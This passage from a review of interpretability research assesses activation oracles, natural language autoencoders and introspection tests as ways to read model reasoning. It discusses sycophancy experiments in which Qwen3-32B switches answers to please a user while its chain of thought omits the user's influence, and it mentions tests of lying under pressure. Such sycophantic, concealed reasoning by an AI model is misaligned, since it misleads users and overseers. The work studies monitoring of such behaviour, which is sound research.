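In the last row, the target reasons about the incomplete problem up to the tested point, where the researchers insert the words from the complete case. The oracle therefore reads activations for identical words from a target in a different state. It gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 pairs. The percentages correspond to 32 and 31 cases, so the one verdict that changed went from "missing" for the complete problem to "not missing" for the incomplete one, which is wrong for both problems. The oracle never correctly identified what was missing, although the post's summary reports one success.

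The oracle reported that information was missing 19 points more often when it really was. This difference probably came from the wording, because it disappeared when the words were the same (last row).

The failure is hard to interpret because Jakkli and colleagues didn't check whether the activations for these few words show that something is missing. Different texts produce different activations, but the difference here may be tiny or unrelated to missing information. A probe trained to distinguish the first row from the last would have settled this.

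A success would also have been ambiguous, because the two problems have different texts. An oracle that could recover the beginning of the prompt from later activations might work out from it that the pool's width is missing. The design only rules out inversion of the tested words. Bersia and Gaintseva's neutral replies are a stricter control because they keep the whole text identical, but they require fine-tuned copies, so they can't test an ordinary model's reasoning.

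### Answers that the target has yet to write

Jakkli and colleagues also gave Qwen3-32B arithmetic expressions with its written reasoning switched off, and asked the oracle which number the target was about to produce. The oracle received the activations either for the whole prompt or only for the markers that open the assistant's turn. It kept giving the same few numbers. For problems with the answers −8,369, 909, 2,408 and 138, its output was "the number 10" each time, and it did no better on 1 + 1.

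Jakkli and colleagues count this among their tasks on which text inversion can't help, but given activations for the whole prompt, the oracle could have recovered "1 + 1" and done the sum. Since it didn't, the failure may have more to do with how the oracle responds to this question than with what the activations contain. Jakkli and colleagues acknowledge that the right number might have been high on the oracle's list of possible answers, which they didn't check. They also compare the oracle's answers with the correct ones. If Qwen3-32B couldn't do the longer sums without writing anything down, its activations wouldn't have contained the correct answers.

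Another test concerned sycophancy, the tendency to adjust an answer to please the user. The researchers used Scruples, a collection of anecdotes in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. They found about 200 prompts for which Qwen3-32B reliably switched from answer A to answer B when the user expressed a preference. Its chain of thought then argued for B without mentioning the user. They built a test set from these prompts, 10 with the preference and 10 without, and asked the oracle questions such as "Is the model biasing its answer?"

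With activations from the whole reply, the oracle distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.60. Most other positions gave little signal. When the oracle predicted from the tokens just before the reply whether the target would choose A or B, its AUC was 0.55. (The post's summary gives about 0.55 for sycophancy itself.) A probe on the same activations reached 0.77 for sycophancy, but Jakkli and colleagues tested it on its own training examples, so this figure is probably too high. The probe could also have learned to distinguish arguments for A from arguments for B, because every sycophantic case ended in B.

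The test set is too small for us to conclude much about the oracle. If each prompt counts once, an AUC of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.13, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.85.

### Explaining why a model is about to backtrack

Reasoning models often stop and reconsider. In one example, Qwen3-32B calculates a final result of −4006 and then writes "Wait, but let me verify the last step again." Jakkli and colleagues generated 2,000 chains of thought about arithmetic and collected 2,300 such turns, choosing ones where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. They gave the oracle the target's activations from a few tokens around the turn and asked it whether the target was missing information, uncertain about something or considering alternatives, and if so, what.

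About 10% of the oracle's answers (230) were both correct and specific. The researchers then removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, which left about 100, or roughly 5% of all turns. A better language model might have removed more. The filter also removes any case in which the oracle did read the target's state but the text gave the same answer.

Two further text baselines are hard to compare with these figures because Jakkli and colleagues don't say how they chose the 181 cases they used. A language model that saw only the words at the tested tokens got none of the 181 right, while one that also saw the user's prompt got 51 right. They write that the oracle outperformed both, but 51 of 181 is 28%, far above the oracle's 10%. Their claim makes sense only if the oracle had answered most of the 181 cases correctly.

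They also tested the oracle's successes by taking cases in which it had given the right reason for backtracking and editing the earlier reasoning so that the target would backtrack for a different reason. The tested tokens stayed the same. For example, the target had checked that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the oracle said that the target was exploring algebraic identities. In the edited version, the target checked only the last digit. The oracle then said that the target was uncertain about the result beyond the last digit, which is correct, but the words "units digit" came immediately before the tested tokens.

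Many edits made the target either stop backtracking or backtrack for an unrelated reason. In the 15 usable cases, the oracle updated its answer correctly eight times, gave the same answer as before five times and changed to a wrong answer twice. All eight correct updates repeated a keyword from just before the tested tokens.

Comparing this with the missing-information test suggests how far back the oracle can read. The tested tokens stayed the same in both tests. The answer changed in 10 of 15 cases when the edit affected nearby text, but in only 1 of 54 when the difference lay mainly in the original problem. We would expect this from an oracle that recovers recent words, but the questions and problems also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

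### Where the oracle picked something up

The oracle did better when it could choose from a list. Jakkli and colleagues had a language model write four possible descriptions of what was happening at a backtracking point, and the oracle chose the right one 66% of the time. A language model that was given only the words at the tested tokens scored 47%, a difference of about three questions out of 15. This text-only model was given little more than the word "Wait" but still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the wrong options must have been fairly easy to reject.

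Jakkli and colleagues also tested how well the oracle predicted neighboring words in the chain of thought. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards producing the right words and penalizes adding wrong ones. For upcoming words, the oracle scored 0.38 and a text reader given the same tokens scored 0.30. For preceding words, the scores were 0.45 and 0.20. The oracle's advantage was larger for preceding words, but recovering those is text inversion. It shows that the activations contain earlier text, which someone with the transcript already has.

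Weak steering gave the clearest evidence of information that wasn't in the text. The researchers added a vector for pirates to the target's activations at different strengths. At a strength of 0.15, the target's reply was nearly identical to its normal one, and a language model reading it detected nothing unusual. But the oracle described the target as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". At 0.5, the target talked openly like a pirate. The experiment tested only one concept in one kind of conversation, but text inversion can't explain the result at low strength.

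Steering pushes the activations in one fixed direction, and narrow fine-tuning seems to do the same. Jakkli and colleagues suggest this is why oracles did well in Karvonen and colleagues' tests on fine-tuned models. A step in a calculation may change the activations much less and more briefly.

### The reply from the developers of a new oracle

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that some of these tests underestimated what oracles can do. Karvonen and Nanda are among the paper's authors. They found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions regardless of the activations. If half the cases are positive, such an oracle has an accuracy of 0.50. But its preference for "No" may be weaker in the positive cases, which we can measure with

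*s* = score for "Yes" − score for "No"

where the scores are the numbers from which the oracle computes the probability of each word. Accuracy depends only on whether *s* is above zero, while the AUC depends on whether positive cases have a higher *s* than negative ones. In a sycophancy test based on Scruples, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83. *Building better activation oracles*, a blog post about the same work, adds that asking whether a response is "somewhat sycophantic" instead of "sycophantic" can change accuracy by 20 points, while the AUC remains fairly stable.

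This is good advice for future tests, but it doesn't by itself explain the earlier result, because Jakkli and colleagues had reported a low AUC, not a low accuracy. They may have calculated it from the oracle's final answers. With only "yes" and "no" to rank, the AUC is

AUC = (share of positive cases called "yes" + share of negative cases called "no") / 2

which is 0.50 for an oracle that always says "No". The hidden signal would then be lost just as it is with accuracy. Jakkli and colleagues don't say which kind of score they ranked. The tests also differ in the size of the target, since Bauer and colleagues seem to have used Qwen3-8B, and possibly in the wording of the questions and the activations supplied. With 20 prompts in the earlier test, even chance could account for much of the gap.

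The argument about thresholds applies more directly to the missing-information test. The oracle's verdicts stayed the same in 53 of 54 pairs, but the probabilities behind them could have shifted.

Bauer and colleagues also found that oracles explain backtracking better when given more activations. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last token's activation, 1.54 with 5 activations, 1.94 with 20 and 2.10 with 50. Qwen3-8B, given the full text and the same question, scored about as well as the oracle did with 20. Jakkli and colleagues gave the oracle only about two to seven activations, which may have been too few.

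However, more activations also make text inversion easier, and the oracle leads the text reader by less than 0.2 points. The text reader had no training for the task, while the oracle had trained on a million examples. A fairer baseline would train a second copy of the model in the same way, but on text instead of activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this early in the project and found similar performance, though they are too unsure of the result to offer it as strong evidence. They add that if such a reader matched oracles on every task, oracles could still show what a particular activation contains, but they would be no better than the text reader for monitoring.

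For their new oracle, they tried to use training questions that don't reward text inversion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a chain of thought in two and writes a question about the second part that should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Sonnet only guesses whether a question meets this condition, and a text reader can often predict where an argument is going. The paper evaluates the new oracle on AObench, a suite that reuses several of Jakkli and colleagues' tasks.

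### Choosing questions that text readers get wrong

Another approach is to look for facts about a chain of thought that a strong text reader misses. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published nine tasks of this kind in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*. They compared probes with GPT-5.2, which reads the text, and with a classifier that uses only word frequencies. They didn't test verbalizers, but the tasks could be used for that.

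In one task, the reader gets the beginning of a chain of thought by Qwen3-32B and has to predict whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The model samples its words at random, so a single continuation would be a poor label, and Ivanova and colleagues generate 50 from the same point. They label the case "yes" if at least 45 stop after 20 to 60 tokens and "no" if at least 45 go on for more than 200, and they discard the rest. They also balance the two groups by length, since longer chains of thought are more likely to be near their end.

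GPT-5.2 answered "yes" to nearly everything and did worse than chance when its examples or settings came from other subjects. Probes trained on other subjects had AUCs above 0.90. The word-frequency classifier, which had no access to activations, also beat GPT-5.2 by a wide margin, so much of the signal must be in the text and GPT-5.2 failed to use it. The probes' lead over GPT-5.2 is therefore not enough to show that they drew on privileged information. Ivanova and colleagues also note that the classifiers had tens of thousands of labeled examples, while GPT-5.2 had a handful at most.

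A different task measures how far the target has made up its mind. The researchers interrupt the reasoning after a sentence, add "So, the answer is:" and record the probability *p*<sub>i</sub> of each option. The value to predict is the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ln *p*<sub>i</sub>

which is zero when the target is certain and highest when all options are equally likely. The best probe explained 42% of the variation on familiar kinds of questions, compared with 25% for GPT-5.2 and 15% for word frequencies. Here the probe had a real lead over both text methods. On new kinds of questions, though, every method typically did worse than always predicting the average.

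Entropy also matters for the dispute about sycophancy. In Ivanova and colleagues' own Scruples task, the target was generally less certain in sycophantic cases, and a classifier that used only entropy reached an AUC of 0.83. The oracle in Bauer and colleagues' test got the same score, so it may have detected only that the target was uncertain, not that the user had influenced it. Uncertainty would still be a fact about the target's state, but the chain of thought often reveals it too, with phrases such as "I'm a bit torn".

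According to *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, the conference version of this work, human reviewers and carefully prompted language models often did no better than chance on the nine tasks, and no method was best on all of them. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on tasks from the set, and these matched linear probes fairly consistently but never significantly beat them.

### Finding the steps behind an immediate answer

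All the chains of thought discussed so far gave text readers information they could use. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) removed the chain of thought by having the target answer immediately. They ask whether NLA descriptions reveal any intermediate steps, which must then happen inside the model.

The experiment used about 900 competition problems, roughly two-thirds from American middle schools and one-third from Hungarian high schools. The prompt contained ten solved examples and stated the new problem five times, which slightly improves the answers. The experiment applied published NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B to the last token before the answer. Five runs of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description on criteria that included whether it revealed the target model's answer, method, intermediate values and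 a coherent line of reasoning.

One of the best descriptions came from Gemma, for a problem about finding the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The description contains the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2, along with some wrong numbers.

Gemma answered only 15% of all the problems correctly and Llama 18%, so Hu and Greenblatt focused on the 123 easiest. Each model got 45 of these right. The table shows how many descriptions met each criterion.

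| The description | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the target's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Singles it out from other numbers | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least hints at steps that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Resembles a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The descriptions for Qwen were much worse than those for Gemma and Llama, which often contain relevant fragments but rarely a line of reasoning. Even these reveal very little about mistakes, which an auditor would most want to understand. Across the 763 problems that Gemma got wrong, only two descriptions showed an error that convincingly explained Gemma's answer.

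The low scores may be partly due to the targets. If the model guesses, there are no steps for the NLA to report, and the model may not have computed its answer by the layer the NLA reads, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Hu and Greenblatt trained probes to predict the first token of Gemma's answer. The probes were right about 80% of the time at the last layer, but at the NLA's layer they did no better than always predicting "1", which is right 35% of the time. The probes had little training data, so this result is tentative.

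Reading a single token could also miss information. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* criticizes the choice of the final position as a convention that might overlook more informative tokens. Hu and Greenblatt have some evidence for reading the last token, because stopping it from using later-layer information at the positions between the problem and itself had a fairly small effect. Most of the relevant computation therefore seems to happen at the last token.

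### Checking whether the steps are invented

A verbalizer that recovered only the problem and the answer can still produce a plausible description by making up the steps between them. The difference between right and wrong answers in the table fits this explanation, because steps leading to a correct answer are easier to invent than steps leading to an incorrect one.

Hu and Greenblatt tested this by asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write imitation NLA descriptions from the problem statements. They then used the reconstructor to turn real and imitation descriptions back into activations. A single imitation usually gave a worse reconstruction than the real description, but the best of ten was just as good. Real descriptions therefore contain some information that one guess tends to miss, but not enough to rule out that they were invented.

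They also checked whether the NLAs are accurate enough to track steps in a calculation. They compared each reconstruction *ĥ* of an activation *h* with the average activation *m* over the problems, after scaling all the vectors to the same length:

FVU = Σ‖*ĥ* − *h*‖² / Σ‖*m* − *h*‖²

FVU is the fraction of variance unexplained, and a value above 1 means that the NLA does worse than giving the same average vector every time. Qwen's NLA scored above 1 across different problems, and all three NLAs did across versions of a single problem that differed only in the price of a can of soup. Gemma's reconstructions did change with the price, so a value above 1 doesn't mean that the descriptions ignore it, but the errors were larger than the differences that a change of price makes.

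In another experiment, Hu and Greenblatt tried to correct Gemma's mistakes. One problem asks for the smallest *n* for which neither 2<sup>*n*</sup> + 1 nor 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 is prime. The answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a class of non-primes whose smallest member is 561. Hu and Greenblatt replaced the mistaken idea in the description, turned the original and edited versions into activations, and added the difference to Gemma's activation. Gemma then answered 6.

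This is weak evidence that the description had found the cause, because unrelated vectors worked about as often. Over 65 promising problems, a problem's own vector corrected the answer 11 times and a vector from a random other problem did so 10 times, so disturbing the activation was apparently enough to correct it. Claude Opus could also guess the Carmichael mistake from the problem and the wrong answer, without the description.

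An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B wrote much more fluent reasoning than the NLAs. When given activations from the problem text, it often produced a full solution that led to the right answer, and did so about as often when the target model had got the problem badly wrong. It was evidently recovering the problem and solving it itself. Without those activations, it sometimes solved a different problem. For a problem about dividing 128 students into teams of eight, it explained how to divide 32 people into groups of eight, and the graders gave this explanation the top mark for coherence.

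Hu and Greenblatt suggest that more accurate reconstruction might reveal more of the reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found evidence against this. They adapted the test to 4,913 problems from the MATH benchmark, with Qwen3-8B as the target, and tracked the score as the NLAs trained. It rose sharply during the first 100 steps and then declined over the next 400, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that naming the method may do little to help reconstruct the activation, so other details gradually replace the method's name.

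Their scoring also doesn't show whether the NLAs invented the steps they describe. The judge sees the problem and the target's answer, and accepts any description that mentions a plausible technique. A problem counts as a success if any of its five descriptions passes. An NLA that recognizes a quadratic equation and mentions Vieta's formula, a standard rule about its solutions, could pass whether or not Qwen used the formula. The decline might therefore mean that the NLAs report less of the target's reasoning, or only that they make fewer guesses about it.

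## Tests of what a model says about itself

Self-reports need controls as much as verbalizations do, because a model is trained on a lot of text about language models and can often infer a plausible answer from the question. The usual control is a cross-model comparison, in which another model answers the same questions about the target model.

### Predicting one's own replies

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models hypothetical questions about their own replies. For example, they asked what the second character of a model's reply would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have written "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". They also asked whether a reply would be an even number or would favor the more wealth-seeking option. They asked about properties of the reply because a model asked for the reply itself could ignore the hypothetical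 framing and just continue the phrase.

The comparison takes three steps. The researchers first fine-tune a model, such as Llama 3.1 70B, on 30,000 examples of questions about its own replies. This slightly changes how Llama replies, so they collect its replies again and use them to fine-tune a second model, such as GPT-4o, on the same number and mix of questions about Llama. Both models then predict Llama's replies to prompts from six datasets that the training left out, without writing any reasoning first. The measure is

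self-advantage = target's accuracy about itself − other model's accuracy about the target

If both models relied only on patterns in the training examples, neither should have a consistent advantage.

| Model to predict | Its own accuracy | Other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The advantage appears in both directions, so a difference in general ability can't explain it. More data doesn't seem to remove it, since GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. But the models needed the training. Before it, GPT-4o was right about itself only 32.6% of the time, and the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer.

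A second experiment tested whether a model had merely memorized how it behaves. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o that had already learned to predict itself on 1,000 replies by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fine-tuning included no hypothetical questions, but it also changed GPT-4o's behavior on other prompts. Where the old and new behavior differed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time.

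### Self-simulation and resemblance

A model could succeed at this task without examining its own states. Binder and colleagues suggest that it simulates itself, with some layers working out the reply it would have given ("Fuji") and later layers extracting the second character. This would explain why the models failed on properties of longer replies, such as the sentiment of a movie review or the name of a story's main character, which a model can't work out in a single step. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time.

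Self-simulation counts as privileged on the looser reading because it uses information that the other model lacks, but not on the strict one, because anyone can give Llama the phrase and read its reply. It also seems to fail the definition based on equal computation. For a short reply, running Llama on the phrase takes about as much computation as asking it the hypothetical question and reveals the reply directly, while Llama's own prediction is right only half the time. Song and colleagues, who proposed that definition, nevertheless cite the result as evidence of privileged self-access.

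Another objection is that a model always resembles itself more than any other model. Suppose Llama and GPT-4o both answer by guessing what a sensible model would write. Each would rely on its own habits and so be more accurate about itself, even if it had no special access to its internal state.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this resemblance. They tested 21 open models, some of which differ only in their random initial weights, and gave them no training for the task. In one experiment, the models compared two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. The researchers measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it gives the sentences:

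Δ<sub>direct</sub> = log *P*(*S*<sub>1</sub>) − log *P*(*S*<sub>2</sub>)

They also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favored one answer (Δ<sub>meta</sub>). If model A has access to its own probabilities, its Δ<sub>meta</sub> should match its own Δ<sub>direct</sub> better than it matches model B's Δ<sub>direct</sub>, even when the two models are nearly identical.

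The models' answers did not match their own probabilities any better than they matched other models' probabilities. On the 294 sentence pairs that divided the models, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities was never above 0.25, and it was about as high when the probabilities came from a near-copy. With similarity held constant, a model's answers matched the probabilities of unrelated models slightly better than its own. The results were the same when the models chose between two continuations of a text, even for random strings of words, which have no correct answer that could make different models agree.

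This doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues' result, since their models also did poorly before training. And with such a low correlation, any self-advantage could only be small. But comparing near-copies is a much stricter test than comparing Llama with GPT-4o.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song and colleagues tested whether models can judge their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. In an earlier study, a model had written a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged whether its temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues repeated this with four GPT and Gemini models but varied the request, asking for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one or just a sentence. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real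 setting. They judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models that saw the same prompt and sentence.

Temperature is an unpromising subject for these tests because it takes effect only after a model has computed its scores for the next word, so the activations contain no direct record of it. The model's only evidence beyond the text itself is the probability it assigned to each word it wrote.

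### Four tasks without extra training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for a self-advantage in models that had not been trained to predict themselves. Their Introspect-Bench has 796 items in four tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the models generally scored higher on themselves than other models did on them (*p* = 0.021).

The results for individual tasks are less clear. The published scores include a row for each of ten models and a separate row for self-introspection, so the ten model rows probably show how well each model predicted the others, although the paper doesn't state this. The last column below is the average of those ten rows.

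| Task | What the model has to do | Self-introspection | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-th word | Predict one of the first ten words of a reply | 54.6% | 52.3% |
| Ethical dilemmas | Predict, without reasoning, the choice made after reasoning | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Prompt reconstruction | Pick which of five wordings of a question led to a response | 39.1% | 43.4% |
| Heads-Up | Give ten indirect clues to a secret word, for a fresh copy to guess | 94.4% | 95.3% |

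If this reading is right, the models had an advantage on two tasks and a disadvantage on the other two. An outsider would also be able to get most of each score. Heads-Up can hardly distinguish between models, since all ten scored above 90%. A good clue helps any reader, so a high score doesn't require knowledge of how a copy of the model will guess.

Success on one task didn't always carry over to others. Grok 4.1 Fast had by far the best score on prompt reconstruction, 60.7%, but was below average on the dilemmas. Llama 3.3 70B was best on both the dilemmas and the k-th word task but scored only 42.2% on prompt reconstruction. So a model's score on any one of these tasks is a poor measure of a general ability to introspect.

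Naphade and colleagues also asked whether GPT-5.2 knows what it will choose after reasoning. They measured how far its predictions were from the choices it went on to make, using the divergence

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ln(*p*<sub>i</sub> / *q*<sub>i</sub>)

where *p* is the distribution of its choices after reasoning. The divergence was much lower when *q* was its prediction than when *q* was its immediate answer to the dilemma. They conclude that the model has access to its longer-term behavior. But this measure heavily penalizes confident answers. If a model chooses each option half the time after reasoning, an immediate answer that is 99% confident has a divergence of 1.61, while a prediction of 70% has a divergence of only 0.09. The request for a prediction may simply have made GPT-5.2 less confident.

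### Labels from a model's own activations

Researchers can also ask a model about a quantity they have measured in its activations, rather than about its behavior. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences about everyday actions into two groups by where the model's activations for them fell along some direction. They then showed the model labeled examples and had it label new sentences. They interpreted its success as a sign that it could monitor its activations.

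Singh and colleagues found that the text was enough to predict the labels. In one version, the direction came from a probe trained to recognize morally wrong actions, so the model could do well by judging whether the actions were wrong. When they shuffled the moral labels before training the probe, the direction was no longer related to morality, and the model's accuracy fell to near that of always choosing the more common label. In the other version, the direction was one along which the activations vary most. Linear classifiers that used only the average input embedding of each sentence matched or exceeded the model's accuracy.

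The same problem affected a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a model's prompt states a falsehood, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The model must predict which of three groups the example belongs to, where the groups are defined by how strongly the model's activations favor the false answer or the true one. Accuracy ranged from 0.42 to 0.54 across two models and two kinds of label. Classifiers that received only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored between 0.50 and 0.57 and matched or beat the model in every case.

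The classifiers show that these tasks don't require privileged information. The shuffled labels are weaker evidence that the models lack it, because an arbitrary direction in a space with thousands of dimensions may be impossible to identify from the examples in a prompt, even for a model with perfect access to its activations. A probe trained on the activations with the same number of examples would show how much a model could have learned.

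*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) removes textual clues from a related test of whether models can control their activations. The models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, they receive a score, such as a probe's measure of how positive their activations are, without being told what it measures. The probe's output rose over the session when the score rewarded positive activations, but it also rose when the score rewarded negative ones or was random. Some differences between these conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and varied across the four models and three datasets. The test is also difficult, because the model has to work out what the score measures while writing the same words every time.

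A report can be accurate on ordinary text without depending on the state it describes. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models to report quantities such as the activation of a single neuron. After ordinary training, the reports correlated strongly with the true values. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value during a run and left the text unchanged, the reports for many neurons, especially in late layers, no longer tracked the value. The models had learned to estimate the value from other signals that usually accompany it, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass.

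A good test therefore needs both natural and altered neuron values. A model that succeeds only on natural values may be inferring them from the input text instead of reading the neuron, while one that succeeds only on altered values may be detecting anomalies. Training on both kinds eliminated most of the reliance on the input and made reports about natural values more accurate on unfamiliar text. These gains didn't transfer to neurons or layers left out of training.

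### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could detect changes to their activations without being trained to do so. To make a vector for capital letters, for example, he subtracted a model's activations on an ordinary prompt from those on a prompt written in capitals. He then told the model that he might inject thoughts into it, added the vector to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time.

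The visible text is the same with and without the injection, so text inversion can't explain the model's report of the injected thought. The model also can't be inferring the injection from its own strange output, because it reports the thought immediately. Lindsey requires a report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes, and this dependence must not run through the model's output. He also requires the model to represent internally that it is in this state, but his experiments give only indirect evidence of that.

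Singh and colleagues accept that the method tests privileged access, but they question whether the model detects an intervention or only that something is unusual. They added a condition in which they left the model's activations unchanged and used the prompt to tell it that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had detected real injections fairly well, often reported these cases as injections too. This isn't clearly a mistake, since the only other option was to report that nothing had happened. But when the models could also attribute the change to the prompt, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention" in every condition.

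Singh and colleagues' result shows that reports of injected thoughts can't be trusted to identify an intervention. It doesn't rule out introspection because, as they acknowledge, a model could monitor its states without knowing what caused them.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B and measured separately how often each model noticed the injection and how often it named the right concept. Qwen noticed the injection in up to 54% of its coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. For Llama, the figures were 32% and 13%. Neither model reported an injection in any of the 80 trials without one.

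The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept, and 74.8% of Qwen's were "apple". Even the correct answers may not come from recognizing the concept, because the injected vector makes the model more likely to mention it. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, it named the right concept much less often. They conclude that the models detect an anomaly without identifying it.

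Some of the detections may also reflect a tendency to say yes. With an injection at one of the better settings, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often at the same setting, so this tendency doesn't explain the whole effect.

Detecting an injection may be easy for a model. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations of one, and asked the model which sentence it was. The vector was four times as long as a typical activation. They repeated the test on versions of the model saved during training. They also trained a probe to find the sentence from the activation at the end of the prompt.

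| Version of the model | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The probe reached 37.2% even before training, when the model's weights were random, so the vector leaves a trace even in a model that has learned no self-monitoring. Success at this task is therefore weak evidence that a model could report a subtle step in its own reasoning. The 89.6% accuracy also fell to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

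*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reaches a more positive conclusion about a similar task, in which a model reports the position of an intervention or says there was none. It argues that, before answering, the model processes information about its state and regulates how to express it. This is evidence about mechanism, which accuracy alone can't provide, but the information may still be as simple as the trace Rubin and colleagues found.

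### Preferences that common sense can't supply

Fine-tuning can also give a model something new to report without altering its activations by hand. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used this approach to instill random preferences in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for a condo, and gave each random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. Macbeth might like low ceilings and dislike natural light. He chooses the option with the higher value of

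*U* = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> *x*<sub>i</sub>

where *w*<sub>i</sub> is the weight of an attribute and *x*<sub>i</sub> is how much of it the option has. The models trained on 50 choices by each decision-maker but never saw the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues then used a new set of choices to estimate the weights that the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlation between the reported and learned weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which could rely only on common sense, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Further training on correct reports about half of the decision-makers raised the correlations for the other half to about 0.75.

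The fine-tuned models clearly beat the original models, which serve as an input-only baseline. This is good evidence that the reports draw on something in the weights. However, Plunkett and colleagues point out that learning to make the choices may also have taught the models to describe them accurately without introspection. A cross-model comparison would be hard to interpret because GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini learned from the same choices. GPT-4o mini's reports might therefore describe GPT-4o's preferences about as well as GPT-4o's own do.

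In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) used the same kind of task to study when accurate reports emerge. They trained Qwen3-32B on choices alone. At step 1,000, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller Qwen3 models also learned to choose well, but their reports didn't become accurate, and the 4B and 8B models tended to report the opposite of their choices. A model can therefore learn to make the choices without learning to describe them accurately.

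Atkinson and colleagues also removed, one layer at a time, the weights that fine-tuning had added, and found that by step 3,000 the preferences had moved five to six layers earlier in the model. They suspect that this lets the layers that turn information into words use the preferences. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in Qwen3-14B, which had reported poorly on itself, and its reports became much more accurate.

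They also measured how much each part of the added weights contributed to the choices and to the reports. In 32 pairs of models, the two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. This suggests that accurate reports come partly from the same parts of the model as the choices, which reduces the worry about causal bypass.

### Describing one's behavior in general

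Invented preferences are useful for a test, but developers care more about how a model behaves when a user pressures it or when it can cheat. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine small and frontier models to predict their own behavior, testing three of them both with and without reasoning. They used nine sets of behavioral tests, covering topics such as sycophancy, discrimination and lying under pressure. In the sycophancy test, for example, a model predicts how often it abandons a correct answer in each academic subject when a user pushes back. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates.

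| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |

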